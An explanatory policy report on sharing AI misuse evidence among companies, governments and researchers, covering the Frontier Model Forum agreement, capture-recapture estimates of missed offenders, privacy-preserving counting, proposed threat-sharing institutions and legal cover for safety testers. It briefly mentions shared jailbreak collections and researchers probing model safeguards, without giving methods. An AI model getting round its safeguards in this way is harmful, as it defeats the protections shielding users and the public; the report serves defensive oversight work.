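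Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't do the job because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time, and the two organisations are too close. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Even so, METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But Anthropic can still end METR's access, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor.

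Outsiders are also useful when a company is honest but mistaken. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers that was relevant to chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer who only read the company's documents during those months would probably have missed it too, because finding such a gap requires testing the safeguards directly.

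### What companies already share

Rival developers share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that the members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to detect attackers or design tests.

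The agreement defines a threat as an attempt to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. A fraudster who pays for an account and asks for help with a scam does not obviously fit that definition, so data shared under the agreement is poorly suited to measuring common misuse.

Little is known about what the agreement has produced. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and datasets for testing how models answer questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. The Forum says that sharing has made members' models safer, but it gives no figures, so one company could be supplying nearly all of the material.

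In the most specific public example, Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. Rivals can evidently cooperate when they are all losing something, but this is weaker evidence that they would share data on fraud, where other people bear the losses.

Exchanges with governments are also mostly voluntary. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviews some models under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes these reviews as pre-release evaluations, so they can show what a model can do but not how customers later use it. Anthropic does not say how often it passes findings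 from its misuse investigations to authorities and industry partners.

The US government also runs Gold Eagle, a Treasury Department clearinghouse that helps companies and officials find and repair software flaws (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). A list of flaws, however, does not show who is using AI to exploit them. Axios reported that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, told US lawmakers that companies need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing new information about AI threats with the government and one another.

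### Estimating how many offenders everyone missed

Sharing can do more than warn companies about particular offenders. Suppose one provider bans 200 actors for hacking in a year, another bans 150, and 30 appear on both lists. Together they know of 320 different actors. The overlap also lets them estimate how many they both missed. The first provider caught 30 of the second's 150, or 20%. If it catches 20% of all the actors, its 200 bans imply a total of 1,000:

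estimated total = bans by the first provider × bans by the second ÷ actors on both lists = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

About 680 actors would then be on neither list. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch have marks. Because of chance, an overlap of 30 would be compatible with a true total of about 750 to 1,400. That range is wide, but neither provider could estimate the total from its own list of bans alone.

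The calculation assumes that actors caught by one provider are no more likely than others to be caught by the second. This is usually wrong, because both providers are more likely to catch careless actors. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 actors are careless, and each provider catches half of them. The first provider also catches 100 of the 800 careful actors, and the second catches 50. The providers still ban 200 and 150 actors, but about 56 now appear on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 530 instead of 1,000.

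Tips between companies have the same effect. If the first provider warns the second about 20 people and the second bans them, its total rises to 170 bans and the overlap to 50. The estimate falls from 1,000 to 680, although the number of offenders has not changed. The providers could avoid this by recording which bans followed a tip and excluding them from the calculation.

Some errors make the estimate too high. If ten of the 30 shared actors used different names and payment details with each provider, investigators would match only 20 and estimate a total of 1,500. The estimate would also be too high if many attackers used only one provider.

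The estimate excludes people who use only open-weight models, because they cannot appear on either provider's list. There could be another 5,000 of them and the providers would still have lists of 200 and 150 with an overlap of 30, so no formula can recover their number from the two lists. A third list, from police investigations or decoy computers, might include some of them. It would also let statisticians check whether some pairs of lists overlap suspiciously often. Britain's Home Office used several lists in this way to estimate that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013, when the authorities knew of fewer than 3,000.

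### Counting without exchanging the records

Two companies can use a method called private set intersection to find the overlap between their customer lists without showing each other the lists. Each company has a secret key that scrambles identifiers such as phone numbers. The first company scrambles its list and sends it to the second, which scrambles it again with its own key, and they do the same in reverse with the second company's list. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so a person on both lists gets the same code on each. If the companies also shuffle the lists before returning them, they can learn that, for example, 30 customers matched without learning which ones.

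A public scrambling method with no secret key would not be enough. Anyone could scramble every possible phone number and look up the results.

Adding up totals is easier. Suppose three companies have banned 200, 150 and 90 accounts. The first adds a secret random number, say 5,731, to its 200 and passes on 5,931. The second adds 150 and passes on 6,081. The third adds 90 and returns 6,171, from which the first subtracts 5,731 to get the total of 440. No company has revealed its own figure. The first and third could work out the second's figure by comparing the sum the first sent with the sum the third received, but more elaborate versions prevent this by splitting every figure into random pieces. Employers in Boston have used such a method to measure the gap between men's and women's pay without disclosing their payrolls.

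These methods protect the records but don't make them accurate. A company could still leave its worst customers out of its records, so an auditor would have to check them. The companies would also have to agree on what to count as an "actor", which could mean an account, a person or a whole criminal group.

### A secret centre and a public exchange

Two proposals from 2026 would create permanent institutions for sharing such evidence. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre for the United States. Rebecca Hersman formerly directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* calls for an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, which collects signs of online fraud.

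| | Fusion centre | Public exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Who would run it | Government and AI companies, with shared governance | A body that governments set up to serve the public interest |
| Who would supply data | AI companies and intelligence agencies | AI providers, cloud platforms and other companies that host AI agents |
| What it would collect | Suspicious patterns of behaviour, high-risk prompts and answers, test results, signs of foreign misuse | Signs of attacks by AI agents |
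| First priority | Biological threats | Cyberattacks |
| Who would see the results | Staff with security clearance, and companies in less secret form | Policymakers and the public |

Hersman proposes first bringing senior officials and companies together to agree on how to govern the centre. They would decide where to house it, sign agreements on confidentiality and competition law, and arrange security clearances and classified computers. The centre would start with biological threats and rehearse possible crises, then expand to cover other threats and include more companies and foreign partners.

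A company might send the centre a pattern of worrying requests. Analysts would compare it with classified intelligence about weapons programmes and return their findings without the most secret details, so that the company could adjust its safeguards. This would help in cases like Anthropic's biological ones, where the company could not tell the purpose from the questions alone, because an intelligence agency may know who employs the person asking.

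Hersman would keep identifiable user logs out of the centre. This would protect privacy, but analysts could not tell when two companies had reported the same person unless the companies matched the reports using a method like the one above. The centre would also do little to settle public arguments about risk, because most of its evidence would be secret.

The exchange would be better able to inform the public. Its proposer leaves most of the details open, but it would combine records that mean little separately. A cloud company might see a rented server scanning thousands of websites, while an AI provider sees an account being used to write commands for the same targets. If the times and addresses match, the exchange would have good evidence of an AI-assisted attack. If the combined data showed that one model had substantially helped attackers in many cases, the government could require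 stronger safeguards for that model. If the data showed that AI helped attackers most with phishing, employers could improve staff training and email filters.

Including cloud platforms would also help detect misuse of open-weight models. The developer of such a model cannot see an attacker running it on a rented server, but the company renting out the server may notice the attack. Neither would see an attacker who used their own hardware. Unless a law required companies to contribute, the exchange would also depend on what they chose to send.

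### Why companies hold back

Privacy is a stronger reason not to exchange whole conversations than not to exchange totals or coded identifiers. The greater danger with shared identifiers is that one company's mistakes spread to others. If 5% of the 320 banned actors in the example were innocent, a common blacklist would shut those 16 people out of both services. Each company should therefore treat an identifier from another company as a reason to investigate, and give the customer a way to appeal.

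Competition law makes companies cautious about sharing data because regulators watch for rivals that pool information. Hersman points to a 2014 statement by the US competition authorities, which accepted that well-designed sharing need not break the law. The centre could also combine anonymised data itself so that competitors never saw one another's records. The problem seems manageable as long as each company decides separately how to act on what it learns. Rivals that agreed which customers to refuse would have a weaker legal defence.

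Legal liability is harder to address. Weapons-related findings may fall under export controls, and a company that sends them to the wrong person could face criminal charges, so saying nothing is safer. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies will share less if sharing a near miss triggers a duty to report it. Hersman wants safe harbours, which protect companies that share in good faith, and barriers that stop officials from using the information to punish anyone. Such protection should cover the act of sharing but not the conduct the shared records reveal. Otherwise a careless company could put its evidence out of a regulator's reach by sending it to the centre first.

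A shared store of jailbreaks and dangerous answers would also be an information hazard and an obvious target for spies. Hersman would restrict the most sensitive parts to a small group of US citizens with security clearance. Governments withhold information for similar reasons. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls two-way sharing a well-established practice but accepts that some intelligence would reveal its sources. These risks don't justify withholding a yearly total, which would be almost useless to an attacker.

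Commercial incentives may be the hardest obstacle to overcome, because openness can make a careful company look bad. Suppose one provider has 500 offenders and catches 400, while another has 2,000 and catches 200. If both publish their bans, the first seems to have twice as much misuse, although it has a quarter as many offenders and catches 80% of them, compared with 10% for the second. Publishing only combined totals would avoid this, but customers and regulators could no longer tell the two providers apart. A better option would be for each provider to publish an estimate of the share of offenders it catches, based on a random audit.

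### Access and protection for researchers

Most of these arrangements do not include university researchers or campaign groups. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) calls for channels connecting AI developers with social media platforms, outside researchers and people who work to prevent violence. Researchers often study small websites that would never join an industry forum. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, set up a group for sharing signals in early 2026, but the group is for member companies and platforms in the forum's advisory programme.

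Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act goes further because it can compel a company to provide data. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the researcher's independence, funding and data security, and whether the project concerns a systemic risk in the EU. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The company can ask the regulator to change the order if it does not have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

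This route to non-public data opened only in October 2025. A separate rule gives researchers access to public data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. The law could help answer questions that outside sampling left open. For example, Fontana and colleagues could not tell how many of the 1,436 Grok conversations with missing images had involved abuse, but an approved researcher could ask X for its removal records. However, the law covers a chatbot only if it belongs to a designated service, and it does not give researchers a general right to study AI companies' usage logs.

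Researchers who test models without permission take legal risks. A company's terms may forbid attempts to get past its safeguards, and the company can sue anyone who tries or close their account. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that later estimated Grok's output of sexualised images, over how it had gathered data for reports criticising X. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, but even a failed lawsuit can be very expensive for a small organisation. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but this does not stop companies from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot will help with fraud.

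Companies could promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if the researchers avoid harming users, report serious flaws privately and allow time for repairs before publishing. Criminals also claim to be testing security, so researchers could register their projects in advance. Registering with a university or public body would be preferable because a company that chose its own testers could exclude its critics.

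In many countries, testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse imagery would require a change in the law, because creating such an image is a crime whatever the purpose. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations run these tests.
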